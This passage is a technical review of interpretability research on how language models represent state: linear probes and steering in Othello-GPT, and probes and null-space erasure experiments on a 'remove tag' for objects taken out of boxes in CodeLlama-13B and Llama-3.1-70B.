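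Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The model stores m = c·t. Since each player is to move about half the time, a given value of m occurs with black discs about as often as with white ones. Recovering the colour requires the product m·t, which a nonlinear probe can compute but a linear probe cannot, even if t is also present in the activation. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probes computed this product. When he trained a linear probe only on positions with black to move, where colour and ownership coincide, it was nearly perfect. Its directions were almost the exact opposite of those from a probe trained only on white's turns.

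Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the new labels systematically. A linear probe for mine, yours and empty classified 90.9 per cent of squares correctly at the earliest point they measured and up to 99.6 per cent in later layers. With colour labels, a linear probe never exceeded 75.0 per cent, but the nonlinear probe reached 98.7 per cent. The two linear tests used the same model, activations and type of probe, and differed only in their labels.

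Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found nearly the same gap in a model they trained themselves, 99.5 per cent against about 75. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares probes with a floor, the score obtainable from simple features of the input alone. For Othello, a probe with colour labels does no better than a floor based on where discs have been placed, while a probe with mine/yours labels scores well above it.

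Nanda recounts that Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing extra computation on a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, an author of the original study, had expected the representation itself to be nonlinear. Wattenberg later co-authored the paper that found the linear representation.

### Steering with the probe's directions

Nanda's first interventions changed only the activation after layer 4. He reversed the sign of its component along a square's "mine" minus "yours" direction and multiplied that component by a scale between 0 and 16. A scale of 1 gives the mirror reflection described earlier. This worked in most of the few cases he tried, but some needed a different scale or layer, and the newly legal moves usually remained less probable than those that had been legal all along.

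Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient method with steering in every layer. They added the probe's "mine" direction for a given square and layer to turn an opponent's disc into one's own, and the "empty" direction to remove a disc. The paper gives no value for the steering strength. They tested the method on 1,000 cases and scored it the same way as the gradient method.

| Intervention | Average errors when flipping a disc | Average errors when emptying a square |
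|---|---|---|
| None | 2.723 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent on the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Addition of the linear probe's direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Adding the directions worked as well as the gradient method for flipped discs and better for emptied squares. This is good evidence that the later layers use the directions as representations of mine, yours and empty, because damage to the activations alone would be unlikely to produce the exact set of legal moves for a different board.

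When Nanda and colleagues edited too few layers, the model's predictions often stayed the same. They suggest that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or that the model partly repairs its computation afterwards.

The score checks only the model's top-ranked moves, up to the correct number, so an illegal move could receive considerable probability without counting as an error. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, used a stricter criterion that counts every move with a probability above 1 per cent as predicted. Their linear edits, again in every layer, still came close to zero errors, even when they changed several squares at once. However, they tried ten edit strengths between 0.25 and 2.5 for every test case, so their result shows that a suitable strength exists for nearly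 every case, but one fixed strength might do worse.

Successful steering with a direction also doesn't prove that the model uses that exact direction. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that, in models trained on several versions of the rules at once, directions from a probe for ordinary Othello steered boards in a variant called DelFlank about as well as DelFlank's own directions, although the two sets were only moderately similar. The study notes that editing every layer maximises the steering strength but may overdo the intervention. A strong edit repeated at every layer can probably succeed even if the direction is only roughly right.

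### How the model encodes an empty square

The model can identify an empty square just by checking that the square's token has not occurred, because a played square never becomes empty again. To classify a disc as mine or yours, however, it has to work out every capture that affected the disc.

Nanda and colleagues used the model's weights to calculate what the first layer's attention heads write into the activation when they read a move. They compared this with the probe's "empty" direction for the same square, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. The average was −0.862, so "empty" is close to the reverse of "this square has been played". A probe that only had to tell empty squares from filled ones was 76.8 per cent accurate before the first attention step and 98.9 per cent accurate immediately after it. Probes for ownership take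 several more layers to reach that accuracy.

Empty squares also have their own axis. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that combines one vector per square with one vector per class, instead of learning 192 separate directions. It reached 99 per cent accuracy with little more than half the parameters, but only if the class vectors had at least two dimensions. The main axis separated empty from filled squares, and the second separated the current player's discs from the opponent's. The three classes therefore cannot lie on a single line with "empty" between "mine" and "yours". Lee and colleagues could also recover the ordinary linear probes from this probe's weights, which suggests that the separate directions come from a common structure.

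Emptying a square works at least as well as flipping a disc. It produced 0.02 errors on average, and at most 1 per cent of cases contained a mistake, compared with at most 5 per cent for flips. The test is demanding because an emptied square can become a legal move, and the model has never seen a game in which a player uses the same square twice. Emptying may work well because the model derives "empty" from a single simple signal, so a push along one direction changes most of what the later layers use. The paper does not test this explanation.

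### Where the model uses the signal

Probe accuracy stays near its peak through the last layers, but edits there have little effect. Hazineh and colleagues took a position with two possible next moves, played the second move, and changed the activation at one layer so that the probe's output matched the board after the first move. They then compared the model's scores for all possible replies with its scores when the first move had been played. Over 50 games, the edit worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last two layers it had no effect on the prediction, although the probe was about 99.5 per cent accurate there.

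They also trained smaller models. Even one with a single layer and a single attention head chose a legal move about 95 per cent of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it. But editing the internal representation of the board in one-layer models did not change their moves as it should have. A model with four layers and one head responded to these edits much like the full model.

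Hazineh and colleagues take this to mean that shallow networks represent the board without using it. At least for edits made after the final layer, a more mundane explanation is that no later layer remains to turn the edited board into new moves, so the edit can affect the output only if the probe's directions happen to align with the directions that determine the final scores. The same applies to a lesser degree to the last layers of the full model, where the model may already have used the board and the probe would be reading a leftover representation.

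*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looked for a second copy of the board. It trained a three-way probe for each square after layer 5, with 99.4 per cent accuracy, then removed the two directions each probe depends on and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell to 33 per cent, which the paper describes as chance. (Always answering "empty" would normally score higher, so the measure may give the three classes equal weight.) One round of projection was enough here, whereas the word vectors needed 35. The result rules out a second linear copy only in that layer's activation at the latest move. Earlier layers and moves can still supply the information again, which fits with the need to edit several layers.

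The model's representation of the board does not explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. When few empty squares are left, most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. But editing the board representation after move 30 still reduced the average number of errors from 1.988 to 0.112. Late in the game, the model seems to use both the board and a simpler rule, although Hazineh and colleagues, who edited one layer at a time, found weaker effects at that stage.

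### Edits that no legal game could produce

Julian Baldwin extended these interventions in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*. He retrained the model on five million random games and added probe directions in a single layer, both to flip discs and to place discs on squares that nobody had played. In ordinary training data, a square missing from the list of moves is always empty, so the placed discs contradict a rule without exceptions. In his examples, the model's predictions still came close to the correct set of legal moves.

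Some edits affected more than the target square. When Baldwin flipped the disc on A1, the reading for B2 also changed, and the model gave too little probability to a move that was still legal. The directions for the two squares were not at right angles, so pushing along one also pushed partly along the other. Baldwin could not tell whether the overlap came from the model or from the probe, which might have learned that the two squares often have the same owner.

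He then replaced the whole activation. He calculated backwards through the probe's matrix from a desired board to an activation that would produce it, and wrote this over the original. This erased anything in the activation that the probe couldn't read, but the model still separated legal from illegal moves fairly well on the new board. Across about 28,000 replacements, errors were lowest after layers 4 and 5. When he replaced the activation at earlier layers, the model largely restored the real board. At later layers, the model lacked other information it needed to choose moves.

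Baldwin trained a probe to read whose turn it was, with more than 99 per cent accuracy, and pushed the activation toward the other player after layer 1. The board reading did not change at once, but over the following layers the model rebuilt the board from the new player's point of view, with some squares wrong. In one example, it gave high probability to nearly all the right moves and to two illegal ones. This is consistent with the model using the turn to work out which discs are "mine".

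A feature that a probe could read accurately was not always easy to change. Baldwin trained another model on games in which each player preferred moves near one corner. A probe identified the preferred corner with up to 99 per cent accuracy, but a probe on the original model, which had never been trained on such players' games, reached 93 per cent from the positions of the discs. Pushing along the direction for another corner changed the model's top move in some cases, but it never fully removed the old preference and also disturbed the board reading.

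### From one game to language models

The result depends on the training data even within Othello. The model trained on championship games ranked an illegal move first in 5.17 per cent of positions, and nonlinear probes for its board were wrong on at least 9.4 per cent of squares. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that Vafa and colleagues found a model of this kind could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. Replacing a small share of its moves with other legal ones also made most of its games invalid. The model trained on random games did not have this weakness, but Cao and colleagues found that it still assigned more probability to illegal moves as a game went on, up to 7.1 per cent near the end.

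Training a language model on Othello does not show what such models do with ordinary text. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven architectures on Othello, including Llama-2 and Mistral, both with and without earlier training on language. When trained on all the random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Earlier training on language helped little, and on the full championship set it made five of the seven models worse. Yuan and Søgaard also found that the models' activations could be aligned closely with one another, which they regard as stronger evidence for an internal board than probes provide. But models that learn from the same games might also share features other than the board.

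Linear representations also occur in general language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who used linear probes to decode the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from Llama-2. These facts are fixed, whereas Othello-GPT has to update its representation of the board with every move.

Training on Othello also favours a complete board representation unusually strongly, because the model only has to predict legal moves and the board contains everything it needs for that. Nanda estimates that the board takes up 128 of the 512 coordinates in the model's activations, two for each square. A language model has to represent far more with its activations, and it may use a simpler method. To move a chess piece legally, for instance, it could look up where the text last mentioned that piece without representing the other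 squares. The same lookup would often be enough to answer that a key is in a drawer.

The lesson about labels applies beyond Othello because it depends only on the arithmetic of linear probes. In a dialogue between Anna and Ben, a model might represent an object as belonging to the current speaker or to the listener. A linear probe with the labels "Anna's" and "Ben's" could then fail to recover the owner even though the model represents this information. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, especially if a nonlinear probe succeeds. In that case, it makes sense to look for other labels that let the linear probe succeed too.

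The "empty" class is harder to transfer than the other two because discs never leave the board in Othello, so Othello-GPT never had to learn removal. When researchers empty a square, they push the activation toward "never played" rather than "placed there and later removed".

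## Box contents labelled absent, present or removed

In stories, people often remove objects from places, whereas discs never leave an Othello board. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, designed a test that includes such removals. Each text describes the contents of seven numbered boxes and then a series of additions, removals and moves, and the model has to list what one of the boxes contains at the end. Tang and colleagues reworded the task and trained three-way probes on it, with the classes "does not exist", "exists" and "removed". These probes are meant to distinguish an object that was never in a container from one that was taken out, which both had the label "false" in TextWorld.

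### The box task

Kim and Schuster built the task after reanalysing the 2021 Alchemy results. Besides the 62.7 per cent of beakers that had not changed, they counted 24.9 per cent that had ended up empty. An instruction such as "drain the fourth beaker" is enough to show that a beaker is empty, whatever it held before. Only the remaining 12.4 per cent required a reader to combine the starting contents with the instructions. The 2021 probe was right for 86.8 per cent of the beakers in the first two groups and 3.1 per cent of the rest. Almost all the changed beakers it got right were therefore empty, so its accuracy on changed beakers is much weaker evidence of tracking than it first appears. The splicing experiment also involved only drained beakers.

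The box task removes these shortcuts. A program randomly places up to three objects in each of seven boxes, choosing from a list of 100 everyday objects such as a book, a rock or a brain. It then applies twelve random operations. "Put" adds an object to a box, "remove" takes one out, and "move" transfers one from one box to another. Knowing where things usually belong does not help, and in the basic version every operation names the objects it affects, so no sentence empties a box regardless of its contents. The program allows only valid operations, so it never removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it. Kim and Schuster generated 2,200 such scenarios and asked about every box at the start and after each operation, which makes 7 × 13 = 91 questions per scenario.

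An answer counts as correct only if it names exactly the right objects, in any order. Kim and Schuster report accuracy separately for each number of operations that affected the box being asked about, because a model can copy the answer from the opening description if no operation affected that box. Their baseline chooses at most three objects at random from the clauses that mention the box, which is much harder to beat than guessing from all the objects in the text.

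In their first comparison, only text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, consistently beat this baseline. After seven operations on a box, it still listed the contents correctly more than 25 per cent of the time. GPT-3 and Flan-T5 mostly repeated the starting contents. T5, the better of the two models in the 2021 study, became nearly perfect after training on the task, but the same network trained from random weights almost always answered that the box was empty.

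The GPT-3.5 models, which were trained on a large amount of code, all did better than the GPT-3 models, which were not. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) followed this up with openly available models in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* and reached the conclusion in their title. Drożdż and Heilbron question whether code helps with entity tracking in general or only with a task that resembles a program.

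### One text labelled by hand

Tang and colleagues changed the wording of the task, which matters for the probes. The original descriptions have the form "Box 1 contains the peach", and the question at the end starts with the same words, so a model can answer by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what followed it. In the new version, the peach "is in Box 1". This makes copying harder and puts the object before the box number in every phrase. Each of the 100 objects is a single token in the models they studied.

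In one example, the apple starts in Box 0, the peach in Box 1, and the clock and the jar in Box 2. Boxes 3 to 6 contain one object each and never change. After three operations, the model has to complete "Box 1 contains the".

| Phrase | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 | Labels for the pairs in the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening description | apple | peach | clock, jar | (apple, 0), (peach, 1), (clock, 2), (jar, 2): exists |
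| Put the watch into Box 1 | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar | (watch, 1): exists |
| Remove the jar from Box 2 | apple | peach, watch | clock | (jar, 2): removed |
| Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1 | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock | (apple, 0): removed; (apple, 1): exists |

The correct answer is the peach, the watch and the apple. Each label applies to an object-box pair, so an object that moves is labelled "removed" for the box it leaves and "exists" for the box it enters.

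The labels in the last column are local, so they describe what the current phrase does. Tang and colleagues contrast them with cumulative labels, which carry over from one phrase to the next. They do not print a full list of local labels for an example, but the contrast implies that during the phrase about the jar, every pair except (jar, 2) is labelled "does not exist". That would include (peach, 1), even though the peach is still in Box 1. The class name would then be misleading, because it would cover both objects that were never in a box and objects that the current phrase doesn't mention.

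### Seven hundred probes

With 100 objects and seven boxes, there are 700 object-box pairs, and each pair has a three-way probe with its own weights and biases. For each layer, Tang and colleagues trained one set of 700 probes on activations at the object token and another on activations at the box number. All 700 probes in a set receive the same activation at a given token.

When a phrase puts one object into one box, one pair is labelled "exists" and the other 699 are labelled "does not exist". A probe that always predicted "does not exist" would therefore be right 99.86 per cent of the time without learning anything. To deal with this, Tang and colleagues weighted labels by inverse frequency in training, so that a mistake on a rare label counted far more than one on a common label. In testing, they looked mainly at accuracy for the pair that the current phrase is about, such as (jar, 2)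 in the removal.

This measure uses the pair in the current phrase, which either exists or has just left the box, so "does not exist" is never the right answer. The main accuracy figures therefore measure how well the probes separate "exists" from "removed", not how reliably they recognise an absent object. A probe that always answered "exists" would be right for every description and for about half of the labels in the operations. As a check, Tang and colleagues also plotted average accuracy for the current object with all seven boxes and for the current box with all 100 objects, and these averages include absent pairs.

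The class weights also affect what the probes learn at the object token. At "watch" in "Put the watch into Box 1", the model has not yet read the box number. Any of the seven boxes could follow, so the correct label for (watch, 1) is "exists" in roughly one such case out of seven, and an unweighted probe would do best to predict "does not exist". Over all object tokens, however, "exists" is correct for this pair less than once in 700, so its weight is more than 700 times that of "does not exist". In seven such cases, the one "exists" label therefore counts for more than 700, and the six "does not exist" labels together count for about 6. The probe should predict "exists", and so should the probes for the watch in the other six boxes. Six of these seven predictions are wrong, but the main measure counts only the correct one.

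High accuracy at the object token thus requires the activation to encode only the kind of operation, which the model can tell from the verb two words earlier, and not which box is involved. At the box number, the model has read the object, the operation and the box, so its activation could represent all three together.

The amount of data also limits what each probe could learn. The dataset has 5,000 texts with the full twelve operations, and 45 per cent of them were used for training. Shortened versions of these texts and questions about different boxes bring the total to 420,000 items, but these add no new activations for the probes, because a left-to-right model computes the same activation in a phrase whatever comes after it. The 2,250 training texts contain 27,000 operations, and two thirds of these are removals or moves, which both take something out of a box. Divided among 700 pairs,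 that gives each probe roughly 26 removals to fit a row of weights for activations with 5,120 coordinates. A probe can easily memorise so few examples, but the reported accuracy comes from separate test texts. Since the probes generalise this well, the sign of removal probably looks much the same each time.

### Accuracy by layer and token

In CodeLlama-13B, which has 40 layers, Tang and colleagues found high accuracy at both the box number and the object, with higher accuracy at the box number. The signal was strongest around layers 5 to 10. Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, showed the same pattern, with the clearest signal in the same layers. Both models evidently encode in their early layers that a phrase has removed something. Tang and colleagues call this readable sign of removal the remove tag.

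At the object token, accuracy in Llama-3.1-70B never rose above about 0.84. Tang and colleagues explain this limit by the moves. In "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", the label is "removed" for (apple, 0) and "exists" for (apple, 1), but at the word "apple" the phrase has not yet named either box. If nothing in the activation distinguishes the two boxes, the probes can do no better than guess between "exists" and "removed", and they will be right half the time. The three operations are equally common, so

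share of errors = 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

and the highest possible accuracy is 5/6, or about 0.83. (Tang and colleagues round the error to 16 per cent, which gives 0.84.)

The calculation counts each move once, although a move involves two pairs, and it leaves out the opening description, where "exists" is always correct. These two simplifications largely cancel out. For example, a text that starts with one object in each of seven boxes, followed by four puts, four removals and four moves, has 7 + 4 + 4 + 8 = 23 labels. Four of these would be wrong, so the limit is again about 0.83. The pattern of errors also supports the explanation. Most of the mistakes at the object token came from moves, and when Tang and colleagues left the moves out, the object probes in CodeLlama-13B were almost perfect. At the box number, moves did not stand out as a source of errors.

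The earlier text already determines the label at "apple". Since the task allows only valid operations, the apple must be leaving the box it is currently in. A model that tracked the apple's location could have "in Box 0" available as soon as it read the word. The probes could then label the move correctly and exceed 0.84, because an operation can only remove an object that is already in a box and can only add one that isn't. They do not exceed 0.84, which suggests that an object's current location is not linearly readable at this token, although the Othello results show that a linear probe can also fail because of how its labels are defined.

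### Later phrases

In CodeLlama-13B, accuracy at the box number fell roughly linearly with the number of preceding phrases, while accuracy at the object stayed about the same. Tang and colleagues measured this at layer 5, where the signal was most prominent. In Llama-3.1-70B, the signal also weakened at the box number but not at the object.

A removal late in the text is harder to read from its own box number than an early one. This does not mean that the model gradually loses information about a removal, because each measurement uses the activation within the phrase describing the removal, and in a left-to-right model later text cannot change that activation. The distance between the verb and the box number cannot explain the difference either, because it is the same throughout the text. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that a box number late in the text follows more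 mentions of the same box, and information from those mentions may interfere with information from the current one. The object token avoids this problem if its signal comes mainly from the verb just before it.

Accuracy at the box number dropped considerably when the moves were left out. Ordinary removals and additions, the simplest cases in the task, are therefore harder to read there than the overall accuracy suggests. The paper does not explain the drop.

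To test whether removals accumulate, Tang and colleagues trained another set of probes at the box number with cumulative labels. Suppose a text removes the apple from Box 1 and then the banana from Box 2. If the model carried the first removal forward, a probe should be able to read "removed" for (apple, 1) from the box number in the second sentence. Average accuracy over all pairs mentioned so far was close to one third, the level of random guessing among three classes. Accuracy for the pair in the current phrase also fell, apparently because the additional labels made the existing signal harder to learn.

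The remove tag therefore seems to stay in the phrase that describes the removal. To answer a question about the box, the model has to look back at that phrase, since the later phrases don't contain a running list of what has gone. The cumulative probes cover only box-number tokens and only linear signals, so they do not rule out such a list in some other form. (Separate probes for the contents of all seven boxes at the end of the text were also largely unsuccessful.)

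### The geometry of the three classes

Because an object can only be removed from a box it was in, Tang and colleagues expected the probe weights for "removed" to resemble those for "exists" more than those for "does not exist". They compared the rows of the box-number probes by cosine similarity and averaged the results over all 700 pairs. In CodeLlama-13B, a pattern appeared just before layer 5 in which the "exists" and "removed" rows were nearly opposite and the "does not exist" row was closer to a right angle with both. "Exists" and "removed" are therefore related, but as opposite ends of one axis. Their rows were also close to opposite in Llama-3.1-70B.

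The rows for "exists" and "removed" are nearly opposite, as one would expect from how the researchers measured and weighted the classes, since the probe's hardest task is to tell these two apart in the phrase at hand. The right angle formed by the row for "does not exist" is harder to interpret, because cosine similarity ignores length and the paper does not report the lengths. Suppose the rows for "exists" and "removed" are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If the row for "does not exist" is (0, 1), the third class has a direction of its own. If it is (0, 0.01), the angle is the same, but the three classes lie practically on a line, with "does not exist" in the middle.

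Tang and colleagues also tested whether the rows of one class lie within the space that another class's rows span. They took the 700 rows of one class and kept just enough of the main directions in which they vary to account for half of the variance. They then projected the rows of another class onto these directions and measured how much of those rows' length remained. In the early layers, "removed" rows kept more of their length when projected onto the "does not exist" directions than "does not exist" rows did when projected onto the "removed" directions.

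The paper is inconsistent about what follows from this. The text says that the weights for "removed" lie largely in a subspace of those for "does not exist", but the captions for the plots and for the same analysis of Llama-3.1-70B say that the "removed" signal lies in a subspace of "exists". The comparison described in the text matches the text's conclusion, but the captions could also be right. A subspace that contains a vector also contains its opposite, so if the rows for "removed" are nearly the reverse of those for "exists", both sets must lie in nearly the same subspace.

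Differences in subspace size also weaken the text's conclusion. Around the same layers, "does not exist" needed the most directions to account for half of its variance, "exists" needed fewer and "removed" the fewest. A subspace with more dimensions preserves more of almost any vector, so part of the difference would arise even if the two classes were unrelated. A comparison with random subspaces of the same size would show how much, but the paper doesn't report one. The low number of directions for "removed" is perhaps more useful. It fits with a signal that is largely the same for every object and box, which would also explain how the probes could learn it from so few examples.

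### How often the models answer correctly

A readable remove tag doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Tang and colleagues ran CodeLlama-13B with its weights compressed to 8 bits and Llama-3.1-70B with its weights compressed to 4 bits. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model listed a box's contents exactly, by the number of operations on that box. When given no examples, the models received only the text and the start of the final sentence.

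| Operations on the box | CodeLlama-13B, no examples | CodeLlama-13B, no examples, empty boxes left out | CodeLlama-13B, two examples that list every box | Llama-3.1-70B, no examples | Llama-3.1-70B, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
| 2 | 23.1 | 28.5 | 37.6 | 56.3 | 73.7 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 9.7 | 12.3 | 26.5 | 72.0 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 16.0 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 65.5 |
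| 5 | 5.6 | 9.2 | 12.6 | 29.8 | 69.4 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 | 49.7 | 67.4 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 26.4 | 57.3 |

CodeLlama-13B does very badly without examples in the prompt, and Tang and colleagues mainly studied it that way, partly because short prompts need less computing power. Llama-3.1-70B improves a great deal with two examples, so much of its difficulty without them must come from the task's format.

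Without examples, both models do better after an even number of operations than after an odd number. A likely reason is that boxes with one object are easier to get exactly right. Most boxes start with one object, and an operation usually adds or removes one. After one operation, the box is therefore usually empty or contains two objects, while after two it most often contains one again. CodeLlama-13B often fails to answer "nothing" when a box is empty, which is why its accuracy after one operation more than doubles when empty boxes are left out.

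On texts with a single operation, the model often lists the contents of a non-empty box incorrectly. After a removal, the first object it names is correct 84 per cent of the time, but the complete list is correct only 32 per cent of the time. It names 83 per cent of the objects that remain, but only 54 per cent of the objects it names belong in the answer. When it fails, it either repeats the original contents, including the removed object, or adds objects from neighbouring boxes. After an object is put into a box, the first object named is correct 91 per cent of the time and the complete list 19 per cent. In these cases, it tends to name either the original contents or the added objects, but seldom both.

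Most of the study's experiments on how the models work use only texts for which the first object the model names is correct. Some filtering is sensible, because researchers can't learn how a model tracks removals by studying cases where it fails to track them. But checking only the first object is a weak filter. If a text removes the jar from a box that also holds the clock, the answer "the clock and the jar" passes, although it wrongly includes the jar. And because the complete answers are so often wrong, findings from the selected texts may not describe what CodeLlama-13B does on the task as a whole.

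Tang and colleagues trained the three-way probes without this filter, on the full training set, whether or not the model could answer the questions. The probes are highly accurate even though the model's answers are so poor, so the remove tag must also be readable in many texts where the model goes on to give a wrong list. The filter matters more for the interventions, which start from texts that the model originally answered correctly. The interventions also leave out boxes that a removal has emptied, because the prompt ends in "the" and the model cannot grammatically answer "nothing".

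## Erasing the sign of removal to change the answer

The probes could decode the remove tag at two places in a phrase such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", the object and the box number. Tang and colleagues erased the tag at each place to test whether the model uses it there. Erasing it at "jar" brought the jar back into the answer, but erasing it at "2" did not, even though the probe is more accurate there. They concluded that the model treats a removed object as gone from every box, not just the one named, and so predicted that three kinds of text would produce wrong answers.

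### The procedure

Suppose Box 2 holds a clock and a jar, the only operation is "Remove the jar from Box 2", and the prompt ends with "Box 2 contains the". CodeLlama-13B correctly continues with "clock". The experiment uses only texts that the model originally answered correctly, so this text qualifies.

1. The model processes the text up to a chosen layer, for example layer 3.
2. The researchers take the activation at one token of the removal phrase, either "jar" or "2", and project it into the null space of the probe for that kind of token and that layer.
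3. The remaining layers run on the changed activation, and the model writes out its answer.
4. The researchers check whether the answer now includes the jar and, separately, whether it still includes the clock.

They repeated this at each layer, with 100 texts per operation. For an added object, the erasure should instead make the model stop naming the new object and still name what was in the box before. A move counts as two cases, because the question can be about the box the object left or the one it entered.

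The projection adds no information that the jar is present. If the jar reappears in the model's answer, it must come from the opening description, which still places the jar in Box 2 and which the edit doesn't change.

The two scores check for the jar and the clock but, as described, do not penalise extra objects, so a model that listed every object in the text would pass both. Such a list would also count as a success at the box number, so comparing the two tokens is more informative than either score alone.

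### The removed object returns

In CodeLlama-13B, erasing the sign of removal at the object token restored the removed object to the answer when done in the early layers, and worked best at layer 3. Erasing it at the box number had no effect on the removed object. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast. General damage to the activation is unlikely to explain this, because the damage would have to restore one particular word to the answer. However, the paper doesn't report a control with random directions, which would have settled the question.

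Tang and colleagues repeated the erasure at layer 3 on longer texts in which only one operation affected the queried box. Erasing at the object token was about equally successful wherever that operation came in the text. This fits the probe results, where the signal at the object also stayed steady. It also casts some doubt on one of their explanations for the model's errors, that the remove tag weakens over a long text, because the weakening occurs at the box number, where the model apparently doesn't use the tag.

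The erasure may have removed more than the sign of removal. A probe for the jar in Box 2 must also distinguish phrases about the jar from phrases about other objects, which it should label "does not exist". The directions it uses at the object token therefore carry some information about which object the phrase names. If the later layers no longer had the information that the phrase was about a jar, the jar would also return to the answer. A push from "removed" toward "exists" at the object token, with nothing else changed, could separate these explanations, but the paper reports such pushes only at the box number. Under either explanation, the early activation at "jar" affects the answer.

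### More attempts at the box number

An erasure that fails to change the answer may have left some of the signal behind. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested for this in BERT, on sentences where the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They trained separate probes to score each edit from 0 to 1 on completeness, meaning how fully it changed the intended property, and selectivity, meaning how well it preserved another property. In the last layer, iterated null-space projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. Using the same classifiers to push the activation across the boundary scored 1.00 and 0.72.

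Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure has a built-in problem. The subject of an English sentence is always singular or plural, so an activation with number erased doesn't correspond to any text. The checking probes weren't trained on such activations, which may explain part of the low score.

Tang and colleagues also tried several other edits at the box number. They erased the tag in every layer from the first up to a chosen one, and in every layer from a chosen one to the last, in case a single edit left a copy elsewhere. They also pushed the activation across the boundary away from "removed", and separately boosted "exists". None of these edits returned the removed object to the model's answer. However, all of them were linear. Canby and colleagues found that nonlinear edits by gradient descent were more reliable than any linear method in layers 1 to 9 of BERT's 12, so there could still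 be a nonlinear signal at the box number.

The best evidence that erasing can work at the box number comes from added objects. After "Put the watch into Box 1", erasing there in a few early layers removed the watch from the answer and kept the original contents. A similar edit at the same kind of token did not change the answer for a removal.

### Errors after erasing an added object

Erasing at "watch" only partly worked. The model stopped naming the watch but often stopped naming the original object too. Tang and colleagues sorted these errors with a script. In about 80 per cent, the model named the object just before or after the target in the text. In about 10 per cent, it listed objects in order of appearance, usually starting from Box 0. The remaining 10 per cent had no clear pattern.

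The errors with neighbouring objects probably come from the way models look up which object belongs to which box. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) distinguishes three ways to do this. A positional mechanism finds the object by its group's position in the text, such as the second object-box pair. A lexical mechanism finds the group that contains the queried word, here the box number, and returns the object in it. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer from the object to itself, which fails if that object isn't in the text.

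Tang and colleagues found in the same study that the positional signal spreads to neighbouring objects and fades with distance. If the erasure removes what marks the watch as present but leaves a rough indication of its position, a neighbour may end up with the highest score. The model also usually named as many objects as before the edit, so it may work out the number of objects separately from which ones they are.

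The results for moves followed the same pattern. Erasing the sign of removal at the object returned the object to its old box in the model's answer, but erasing it at the box number did not. The results for the new box resembled those for an added object. Tang and colleagues therefore describe a move as a remove tag on the object combined with an "exists" signal at the number of the new box.

### From one token to every box

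When the model reads "jar" in "Remove the jar from Box 2", it hasn't read the box number yet, and the probes gave no sign that it has the jar's current location available at that token. A remove tag there would then mark the jar as removed without specifying a box. If this tag makes the jar a less likely answer, it should do so whichever box the question is about. Tang and colleagues call this global removal.

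Ordinary box texts cannot show whether removal is global. Each object occurs only once across the seven boxes and every removal is valid, so an object removed from Box 2 is no longer in any box. A model that ignores the box number therefore still gets the right answer.

Moves are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. If "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" puts a global remove tag on the apple, the tag should also make the apple a less likely answer for Box 1, where it now is. The "exists" signal at Box 1 would have to outweigh the tag. The model names moved objects correctly in some texts, including those used for the intervention, so the tag must make an object a less likely answer without ruling it out.

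### Scores with and without a removal

Tang and colleagues also looked for global removal without a probe. They compared each object's logit (its score before softmax) in two versions of a text, one with a removal phrase and one without.

The question is about Box 0 in both pairs. In one pair, the apple and the cake are in Box 0, and the second version adds "Remove the apple from Box 0". In the other, they are in Box 1, and the second version adds "Remove the apple from Box 1". The experiment included 500 removals from the queried box and 500 from another box. Each removal from the queried box left one object there.

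Adding a removal phrase to the text raised the scores of most objects in it, sometimes even the removed object's. Tang and colleagues think the phrase makes objects from the text generally more likely as answers. But the removed object's score rose much less than the other objects' scores, and it barely changed on average when the object was removed from the queried box.

A removed object becomes less likely relative to the others if its score rises less than theirs. If a removal phrase raises the cake's score by 1 and leaves the apple's unchanged, the apple's probability relative to the cake's falls by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Tang and colleagues therefore also compared ranks, where the most likely next word has rank 1. Removed objects moved down relative to the other objects in both conditions, even when the removal was from a box the question didn't ask about, as global removal predicts.

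However, the effect was stronger for removals from the queried box. If the model ignored the box number completely, the effect should be about the same in both conditions. Part of the difference in ranks may arise because an object in the queried box starts near the top and has more room to fall. Tang and colleagues think there may also be a box-specific mechanism that is too weak to override the global one.

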